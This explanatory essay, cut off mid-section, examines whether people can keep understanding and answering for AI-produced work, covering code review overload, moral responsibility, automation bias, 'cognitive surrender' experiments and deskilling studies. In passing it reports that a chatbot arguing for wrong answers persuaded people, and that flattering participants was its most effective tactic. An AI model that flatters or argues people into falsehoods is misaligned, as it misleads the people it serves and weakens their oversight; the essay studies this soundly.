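# Can people stay engaged with, and responsible for, the work of increasingly capable AI?

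## What would it take for people to keep pace with AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, mathematical proofs, legal briefs and research papers, and much of this work reaches people in finished form. The person who then has to approve it, sign it or build on it may have had little part in producing it and may not fully understand it. This raises the separate questions of whether people will keep thinking about such work and whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for it when it goes wrong.

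As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems run as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps and use tools such as a code editor. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on computer-checked mathematics, certified a proof found with AI of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The best measurements come from software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from the leading AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter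 as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In September 2026, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company had more than 30,000 agents at work at any one time, and that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of research and development, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year. Here, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected the course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding what they approve.

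### An engineer and 4,000 lines of code

Suppose an engineer at a payments company is reviewing a 4,000-line change written by an AI agent. She reads it for ten minutes, or 0.15 seconds a line, and approves it. Weeks later, the new code charges several thousand customers twice.

Her ten minutes are invented, but partial reading is common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it goes into the product. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells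 AI review tools, sponsored the survey and benefits if human review looks overstretched. Still, the respondents had little reason to exaggerate how much they miss.

### Correct, checked, understood

Engagement means actively thinking about a piece of work by following its reasoning, questioning it and deciding what it is for. Understanding is the ability to explain why a result holds, answer new questions about it and use its ideas elsewhere. Engagement usually, but not always, produces understanding. The engineer could spend a day working through the 4,000 lines and still not understand them, while a colleague might understand them in an hour because of the thinking they did years ago when building the previous payment system.

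Code is correct if it does what it should, whether or not anyone has ever looked at it. Checking is a search for errors by some procedure, which may be automatic. The engineer's change may have passed all the company's tests if none covered a double charge. In mathematics, a formal proof is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Such a proof can be correct, and as thoroughly checked as anything people make, even if no person can explain why the theorem is true. A good engineer can also understand a faulty program well enough to show exactly where it breaks.

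Understanding is harder to observe than the results that tests and proof checkers record, and people misjudge their own. Bodkin and colleagues propose something close to an oral examination, in which an auditor asks the people responsible for a piece of work what it does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to supply the answers. The audit assesses what they understood when they approved the work, not what they learned afterwards. The standard is otherwise modest. A team can share the knowledge, as long as someone can answer on each important aspect, and nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what researchers understand. The engineer with her ten minutes would probably fail unless a teammate could answer for her.

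### Answering, taking the blame and paying

When the double charges come to light, someone will ask the engineer why the code went live. A person is answerable for a piece of work if others can properly ask her to explain and justify it, whether or not she deserves blame. She is accountable if she may face consequences for how the work turns out, such as blame, a sanction or loss of standing. Liability is a legal duty to pay or otherwise put things right, and it can exist without moral fault. For example, the company will normally owe its customers refunds however carefully its staff read the code.

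Philosophers use some of these words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits Gary Watson with distinguishing attributability, where an act reflects the agent's own values, from accountability, where others may make demands of the agent and respond adversely if the agent fails to meet them. David Shoemaker adds a third kind, answerability, tied to the judgments behind a person's conduct. The workplace senses above are simpler and match what managers, courts and customers want to know.

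Causing harm doesn't by itself make a person responsible for it. The engineer's approval helped cause the double charges, but someone who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion can also cause one, and we may well not blame them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for moral responsibility. The control condition is that the person acted with enough freedom, and the knowledge (or epistemic) condition is that they were sufficiently aware of what they were doing.

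The engineer's approval decided whether the code went live, and nobody forced her to give it, so she seems to have had control. But her approval could have protected customers from a double charge only if a fault in the code could have changed her mind. After skimming for ten minutes, she would probably have approved the code whether or not it was faulty. Without engagement, she could still refuse, but she had no basis for doing so.

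Knowledge consists of awareness of the action itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The engineer knew that she was approving a change and that she could read further or refuse. She did not know that she was approving code that charges people twice, which is the description of her action that matters for blame. She would have found out by reading further.

Her ignorance does not automatically excuse her, because she may be to blame for it. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an earlier act or omission that leaves a person unaware that what they later do is wrong. Throwing away a machine's manual before operating it is one example, and skimming 4,000 lines of payment code is plausibly another. Blame for the double charges would then derive from blame for the skimming, provided the person who skimmed the code could and should have foreseen that unread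 payment code might harm someone.

Philosophers dispute how far this reaches. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the benighting act must itself meet the knowledge condition, so the engineer is to blame for skimming only if she knew at the time that skimming was wrong. If everyone on her team skims and her manager praises the speed, she may sincerely think it acceptable, and on this strict view she has an excuse. Critics reply that people could then escape blame simply by not thinking about what they do. The critics seem right about this engineer, who at least knew how long she had read. Their reply applies less clearly to an engineer who reads for a week, still cannot follow the code, and works in a company where nobody else can either. Some philosophers think such cases create a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems appropriate but no person meets the conditions for it.

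The people responsible for the work are therefore not always the ones engaged with it. The company is liable though its directors have never seen the code, and the engineer may lose her job over lines she did not understand. An outside security researcher who studies the program for pleasure may understand it better than any employee, yet owe nobody an explanation. In the survey that Kerner describes, respondents considered a case in which one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it, and an automated system merges it into the shared codebase. Asked who is accountable for how the code behaves, 48% chose the person who requested the change, who may not have read any of it, and 14% chose the person who approved it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative AI does not eliminate responsibility but redistributes it and sometimes obscures it. An organization should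 name a responsible person for every change, but that alone will not ensure that the person reads the code.

### Bainbridge's irony

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers tended to regard the human operator as unreliable and to automate whatever they could. This left the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and in particular watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

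Those tasks need skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also lose the continuous awareness of the plant's current state that comes from controlling it by hand. Yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

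If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person monitoring it "has been given an impossible task," as Bainbridge puts it. The monitor cannot check the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them.

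Not all of this applies to the engineer. Bainbridge drew on studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. A code reviewer instead has far too much to read. Her work is also usually less urgent than a reactor operator's, so she can take a second day if her employer allows it. The argument about practice applies to her almost unchanged. She can judge 4,000 lines of payment code because she once wrote code like it, and she now writes less of it every year.

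### What "keeping pace" compares

To keep pace with AI, people must be able to follow its output as it grows in volume and difficulty. Volume is easier to measure. Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Teams also learned how their systems fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes. Agents now write code far faster than anyone can read it.

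*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change a person submitted grew by 106% in lines over a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Multiplying the two increases suggests that each developer now submits roughly three times as many lines as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

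The time needed for careful reading limits how much engineers can produce with AI. Suppose engineers once spent a quarter of their working time reading code and the rest writing it. If writing took no time and they still read every line as carefully as before, their output could rise at most fourfold. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design: the time taken by the rest of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has described its own shift in these terms, with human review as the new constraint. Output could rise eightfold with the same people, hours and care per line only if reading had previously taken at most an eighth of their time. If it had taken more, an eightfold rise would require people to read less closely or leave part of the reading to machines.

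Public data show signs that people read agent-written code less closely than human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 50.2% of agent-written pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) drew no review comments, against 37.9% of human-written ones. A missing comment does not prove that nobody read the change, and some agent-written changes are surely trivial. In the same data, the share of agent-written changes that receive some review is rising steadily, so neglect is not inevitable.

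With more reviewers or more days, people could get through the 4,000 lines, because an experienced engineer can follow any part of them. Extra time does not help with an argument that no available expert can follow. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. That seems right for ordinary software, and it is mildly encouraging, because an employer can add reviewing time more easily than expert understanding.

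Human capacity depends on how many qualified people there are, how much time they have and how well the work is explained to them. It can grow, but if Bainbridge was right that skills fade without practice, the same automation that increases the load can reduce that capacity. She also saw that the computer could be adapted to people. If people must monitor its decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer has to make those decisions by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where that is less efficient.

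Meta has tried a different adjustment, giving people less to read. Adams and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risk of each change, has an AI model review the safer ones and sends the rest to human reviewers. By the time of their paper, it had put more than 331,000 changes into the codebase. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes led to production incidents a fiftieth as often. Since the system selects low-risk changes, the figures mainly show that Meta can tell safe changes from dangerous ones, which is useful. Whether its engineers are keeping pace depends on whether they understand how the system sorts changes and still know the parts of the codebase that change without their review.

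## Do people check the work that AI gives them?

An engineer who has the time and skill to read a change may still approve it after a glance. Psychologists study this behaviour with tasks much simpler than code review. An experimenter who knows the right answer to a question gives the question to a person, lets them see an AI's answer, and records whether they accept it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting right advice. Someone who accepts every answer never under-relies, even if they check nothing, so how often people agree with an AI is weak evidence of whether they check its answers.

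### Seven puzzles and an unreliable assistant

The best-known recent experiments are in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. They collected 9,593 answers from 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one classic item, which Gizmodo's *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term* reproduces, people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100.

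In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven reworded puzzles of this kind. A third worked alone. The rest had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give a short explanation with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. The participants didn't know this.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right, which is 25 percentage points higher, and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, which is 14 points lower (the paper's abstract gives 15). They opened the chat for a little over half of the puzzles. After asking, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

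Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of relying on one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands part of a task to an outside aid but stays in charge of the reasoning. Nave's example of offloading, in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is using a calculator for a sum.

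Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. The increase was partly justified, because average accuracy also rose, from about 46% to 51%. If the scale measures the share of answers people expected to get right, those working alone were overconfident by about 20 points and those with the chatbot by about 26. More worryingly, people who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

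People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender. Across the three experiments, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 4.4 times the odds of adopting a wrong answer from the AI instead of overriding it and solving the puzzle. People who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored well on a short test of reasoning had lower odds of surrendering. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led some of them to report more trust in it.

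### How many of the errors did the AI cause?

The most quoted result is that people followed wrong advice about 80% of the time, but this exaggerates the damage. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it would give wrong advice and followed the advice on 79.8% of those, so they adopted a wrong answer on about 42 of every 100 such puzzles. Yet they got only about 14 more puzzles wrong per 100 than people working alone. If they did as well as usual on the other puzzles, then in about two-thirds of the cases where people followed wrong advice, they would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

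That makes sense, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people are tempted to give. Someone who had already thought of 100 minutes would get the same answer from the chatbot.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from people's answers. When someone consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted adopting its answer as surrender and overriding it to reach the right answer as offloading. By this measure, 73.2% of such cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. But a person who works hard at a puzzle, makes the usual mistake and then sees the AI make it too would count as surrendering. Wrong answers on this kind of test are weak evidence of laziness. Stupple et al. (2017) timed 391 people on the original three-question version of the test and found only a weak correlation between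 the time they took and their accuracy.

It also wasn't foolish to follow the chatbot. Someone who copied all of its answers would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the average person working alone. Outside the laboratory, chatbots do far better than that on short puzzles, and the participants had no reason to suspect that this one was rigged. Nave accepts this in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), saying that when the AI is right, as it often is, "it makes sense to surrender to it."

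Participants who didn't check the answers can still be faulted, because checking was easy. As Shaw points out in the same call, anyone who stops to verify the tempting answer to one of these puzzles can see that it's wrong. Many people apparently didn't stop, even though the first experiment had no time limit. A reviewer facing 4,000 lines of code has a much better excuse, because checking that much code takes far more work.

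### Is AI a third system of thought?

To explain their results, Shaw and Nave extend a distinction popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. On the usual account, people start with an intuition and deliberate when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI. In their theory, System 3 can supply an answer before intuition does, or remove the doubt that would have prompted deliberation. It can also prompt deliberation, such as when the AI's answer contradicts what the person expected.

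This describes the experience of using a chatbot quite well. But people's accuracy would also rise and fall with the quality of the advice under a plainer explanation, that they take advice from a source they expect to be good. Shaw and Nave suggest that feedback can help separate the two explanations. If people defer only because they think the AI is accurate, seeing it fail should weaken their deference. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, deference weakened considerably but didn't disappear. However, people gradually learning from a handful of mixed results would behave in much the same way.

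People seem to defer to AI more than to other people, though they often defer to other people too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss hard questions about science, logic and probability with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In one of their four experiments, participants relied on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) 83% of the time and on a fellow participant 65% of the time. This may be partly because language models argue more fluently than a typical volunteer.

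Shaw's best argument for treating AI as something new, which he made to Wharton Executive Education, is that a chatbot will answer questions on any subject at any hour, whereas a human expert knows one field and isn't always available. That seems right, and it could greatly change how often people think for themselves. But that change wouldn't require a third kind of thinking, and the experiments don't establish that one exists.

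### Automation bias before chatbots

By 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were writing about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This research distinguishes two kinds of error. A pilot makes an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine because a warning system wrongly reports a fire, and an error of omission by missing a real fire because the system gave no warning. Both can happen in code review, where a reviewer may accept a bad fix that an AI proposes or overlook a fault that it failed to flag.

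In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported "algorithm aversion," in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation," in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a human one. Both findings can be true if people start with high trust and lower it when they see errors. Jones and colleagues found this pattern with chatbots, where participants relied heavily on the AI from the start and relied on it less only when there was evidence that it was inaccurate.

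The bigger change since the 1990s is in the form of the advice. An alarm or a risk score can't respond to a doubtful user, but a chatbot can explain itself, answer objections and try again. Jones and colleagues found that full conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer the AI considered correct, and that flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success.

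### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't follow a piece of work can admit that she can't judge it, rather than approve or reject it. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, because the model they used nearly always got such details wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

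In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a replication that used wrong answers prepared in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, people with access to AI got 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. When an AI answer appeared on the screen unrequested, as it now does in many search engines, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

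Film trivia is an unusual test, because participants had no way to check the answers and in some of the experiments lost nothing by guessing. Still, the effect persisted when participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, which made declining the better choice for anyone who thought they were more likely to be wrong than right. It helps a company when an engineer reports that she doesn't understand a change, but if she has an AI's fluent summary of it, she may not realise that she doesn't.

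### Does a person plus an AI beat the better of the two?

People often justify human review by saying that a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. If so, the two together should beat the better of them working alone. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments allow a rough test of this, because they set the chatbot to be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of right answers in each group.

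| Group | Working alone | With the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8 | about 51 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 51.9 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 38.9 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 63.3 |

In none of these groups did people with the chatbot clearly beat the better of the two alone. Without time pressure or rewards, they scored about the same as the chatbot. With pay and feedback, they scored about the same as people who had no chatbot. With only 30 seconds per puzzle they did worse than the chatbot would have done, partly because they left it closed half the time and partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. (The figures for working alone in experiments 2 and 3 are less certain, since they come from one puzzle per person.)

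The participants could have done far better. Someone in the first experiment who accepted every right answer from the chatbot, and did as well as the average person without AI whenever it was wrong, would have scored about 73%. The participants had most of the ability they needed to reach that score, but they lacked a way to tell which answers to accept, or the habit of checking.

A more accurate AI makes this harder. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95 puzzles out of 100, and its users override its answers at the rates from the first experiment. They would reject about seven right answers and only one wrong one, so they would do worse than if they had copied everything. Real users would probably override a very good AI less often. But the example shows that a human reviewer makes a system safer only if her objections are right often enough. That takes more skill as the AI's errors become rarer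 and subtler.

### Professionals

Doctors and programmers might check AI's work more or less than the undergraduates and paid volunteers who solved puzzles in the experiments. Professionals know their subject and may lose their jobs over a bad mistake, but they also handle far more material and have some reason to trust an AI that has worked well for them for months. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map." He and Nave plan to study medical, legal and educational settings next.

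The existing evidence on office workers is consistent with the puzzle results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, review earlier research in which people with more confidence in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept scrutinising the output. This is a correlation, and some of the reduced effort may be sensible, since people have less reason to check a tool that does their particular job well. But it suggests that experts' self-confidence may protect them against accepting AI output without checking it.

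Jones and colleagues found something similar under controlled conditions. On the whole, their AI was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. Arguing for the truth made it more persuasive only with participants who were already very confident in their own answer. People who know a subject well enough to hold a firm view may therefore be better at telling good arguments from bad.

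Some engineers in the survey Kerner describes mostly check that AI-written code runs and passes its tests. Running the tests is a real but narrow check, so this isn't surrender in Shaw and Nave's sense. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, argues from experience that most software engineers move from offloading to surrender without noticing. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) suggests that teams may not notice either, because inflated confidence hides the growing gaps in their understanding of their own software until it is too late. Neither work includes measurements, but the engineer in the payments company would have been in this position, with no particular reason for doubt until customers complained.

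### Pay and feedback

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This half rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, against 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not become suspicious of all advice. Their accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice was 45.5%, against 30.7% in the control group.

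That is a large improvement for a few dimes, although people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Some of the improvement probably has little to do with AI. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on puzzles that people solved without the chatbot, so participants may have tried harder at everything.

Everyone in the rewarded group received both pay and feedback, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered. Other studies suggest that feedback did more. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only pay. When they reminded people of the stakes before every question, people asked the AI for help with an average of 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and the share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. The share who declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who faced the same stakes without AI.

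Jones and colleagues varied whether participants learned the right answer after each conversation with an AI. With this feedback, participants came to follow a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, people on average did not learn to discount the wrong AI, even after several conversations. It still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate AI persuaded them no more often.

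Immediate feedback requires someone to know the right answer already. The payments company got its feedback weeks later, through many complaints, and most faults in software or legal work take at least that long to surface. An employer could create faster feedback by planting known errors in a small share of the work and telling reviewers at once whether they had caught them. This would take some reviewing time, and the planted errors would have to resemble the ones AI makes.

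### Answering first

Dolan reports that Shaw advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. This is sensible, because they can then compare their answer with the AI's and check where the two differ.

But AI can still mislead people who have already committed to an answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants answered every question and rated their confidence before talking to an adviser. The consistently wrong AI still persuaded them nearly half the time. Nobody saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so the experiments can't show how much answering first helped.

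People can also err by giving too little weight to what an AI tells them. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults chose how to handle a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read a chatbot's response. They became more confident when the chatbot agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. Disagreement did make them see the chatbot as more machine-like and less worth consulting again. These dilemmas had no right answer, so ignoring the chatbot was not a mistake. Even so, writing down a view first is not a check if people then use the AI only for approval.

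Answering first can also use up the time that the AI was meant to save. A doctor can quickly note a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion, but it isn't practical for an engineer to write 4,000 lines of code herself before reviewing the AI's version. She could instead spend five minutes listing the ways a payment system might charge someone twice, then look for how the new code prevents each one.

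### Questions that interrupt

Designers have tried to build checking into the software. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts their efforts into two types. Some encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves. Others help users judge how reliable the AI is, by showing its reasons or level of certainty.

Explanations are the more popular remedy, but their record is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues describe several studies which found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance and may even increase it. Users can take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and relax instead of reading it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale even for its wrong answers, and most people who consulted it followed those answers.

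The other approach uses cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt users and make them think before they can go on. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that these reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, the versions that worked best were often the ones users found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to leave these functions out.

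Ghosh and colleagues looked for a gentler way to reduce over-reliance on AI. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, with an AI that wrote a plan and then a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Others considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one, and may have been worse.

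Users rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, but the questions about assumptions did more to stop them accepting bad work. A company that chose between the two by surveying its staff would probably pick the less effective kind.

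## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to judge its work?

To list the ways a payment system might charge someone twice, an engineer must know how payment systems fail. If AI does most of the writing and repairing, a new engineer may never acquire that knowledge, and an experienced one may lose it through lack of practice, a loss researchers call deskilling.

Both problems would show up in unassisted performance, or how well a person does a task once the AI is gone. There is fairly good evidence that beginners learn less when an AI gives them the answers. The evidence that AI makes experts worse is weaker, and later studies partly contradict it.

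### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it waits for data. All the developers used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. The others had the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

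Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells AI coding tools, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (d = 0.74), which psychologists usually regard as fairly large. On average, developers at every level of coding experience scored lower with AI.

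The two groups differed most on debugging questions, where they had to say what was wrong with a piece of code and why. A likely reason is that the typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and people had to work out how it behaves to fix them. Developers with AI had less of this to do, so they got less practice at debugging, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

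The AI group was only slightly faster, averaging about 23 minutes to the other group's 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, so an employer who saw only the finished code would have preferred the AI group, even though it learned less.

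The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. The developers also didn't need to know Trio for their jobs, and the instructions told them to work fast. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since agents leave people even less to do. That seems likely, though agents would also save far more time than this assistant did.

### Six ways of using the assistant

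Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used it.

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
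| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The average quiz score, weighted by the number of people in each pattern, was about 33% for the first three patterns and about 69% for the last three. So half of the people who used AI did about as well as those who worked without it. One possible conclusion is that developers can avoid the harm by asking for explanations.

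The data don't establish that the way people used the assistant affected their scores, because they chose for themselves how to use it. A strong programmer may be more inclined to ask about concepts, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who is already lost may keep asking the AI to fix the code, which could explain why the people who did this were the slowest and scored lowest. The groups are also tiny, and the best score in the table comes from a group of two. Anthropic acknowledges that this analysis doesn't draw a causal link. To test for one, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask for explanations and others to ask only for code.

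In a smaller comparison, people who retyped the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but scored about the same on the quiz. This suggests that the typing itself probably doesn't help people learn.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three trials with simpler tasks and many more people (1,222 Americans). In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given the solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for those who hadn't (d = 0.42). The AI group also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with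 11% for the other group.

The researchers' method of excluding participants was flawed. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 25% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group.

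The second trial fixed this flaw by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a difference of d = 0.19, which is less than half the original effect. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The flaw therefore probably accounted for much of the first result. In the third trial, which used reading comprehension questions, the effect was again d = 0.42, and the difference in skipping was significant (8% against 1%). That trial's analysis included only 168 people, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

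In the second trial, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly used it to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. People who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as the group without AI.

People again chose how to use the AI, and those who made different choices may have differed to begin with. The 37 people who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than people who had no AI. Both groups had worked alone, so the AI's help can't explain the difference. The people who didn't use the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the short test at the start had found no significant difference between the groups.

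People who copied answers had missed some practice and may also have become less willing to make an effort, but they wouldn't have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. But participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping a problem. People with a job at stake would probably try harder. The researchers warn that such effects may build up over months of daily use. The effects may also wear off within the hour, and trials of about 15 minutes are too short to show which happens.

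### Charging for help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied how much people used an AI by charging different prices for its help. They analysed 124 people who solved logic puzzles with five clues for putting six objects in order. People worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two of the three groups could ask the AI for help, and then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and cost about 1.5 cents in one group and about 3 cents in the other.

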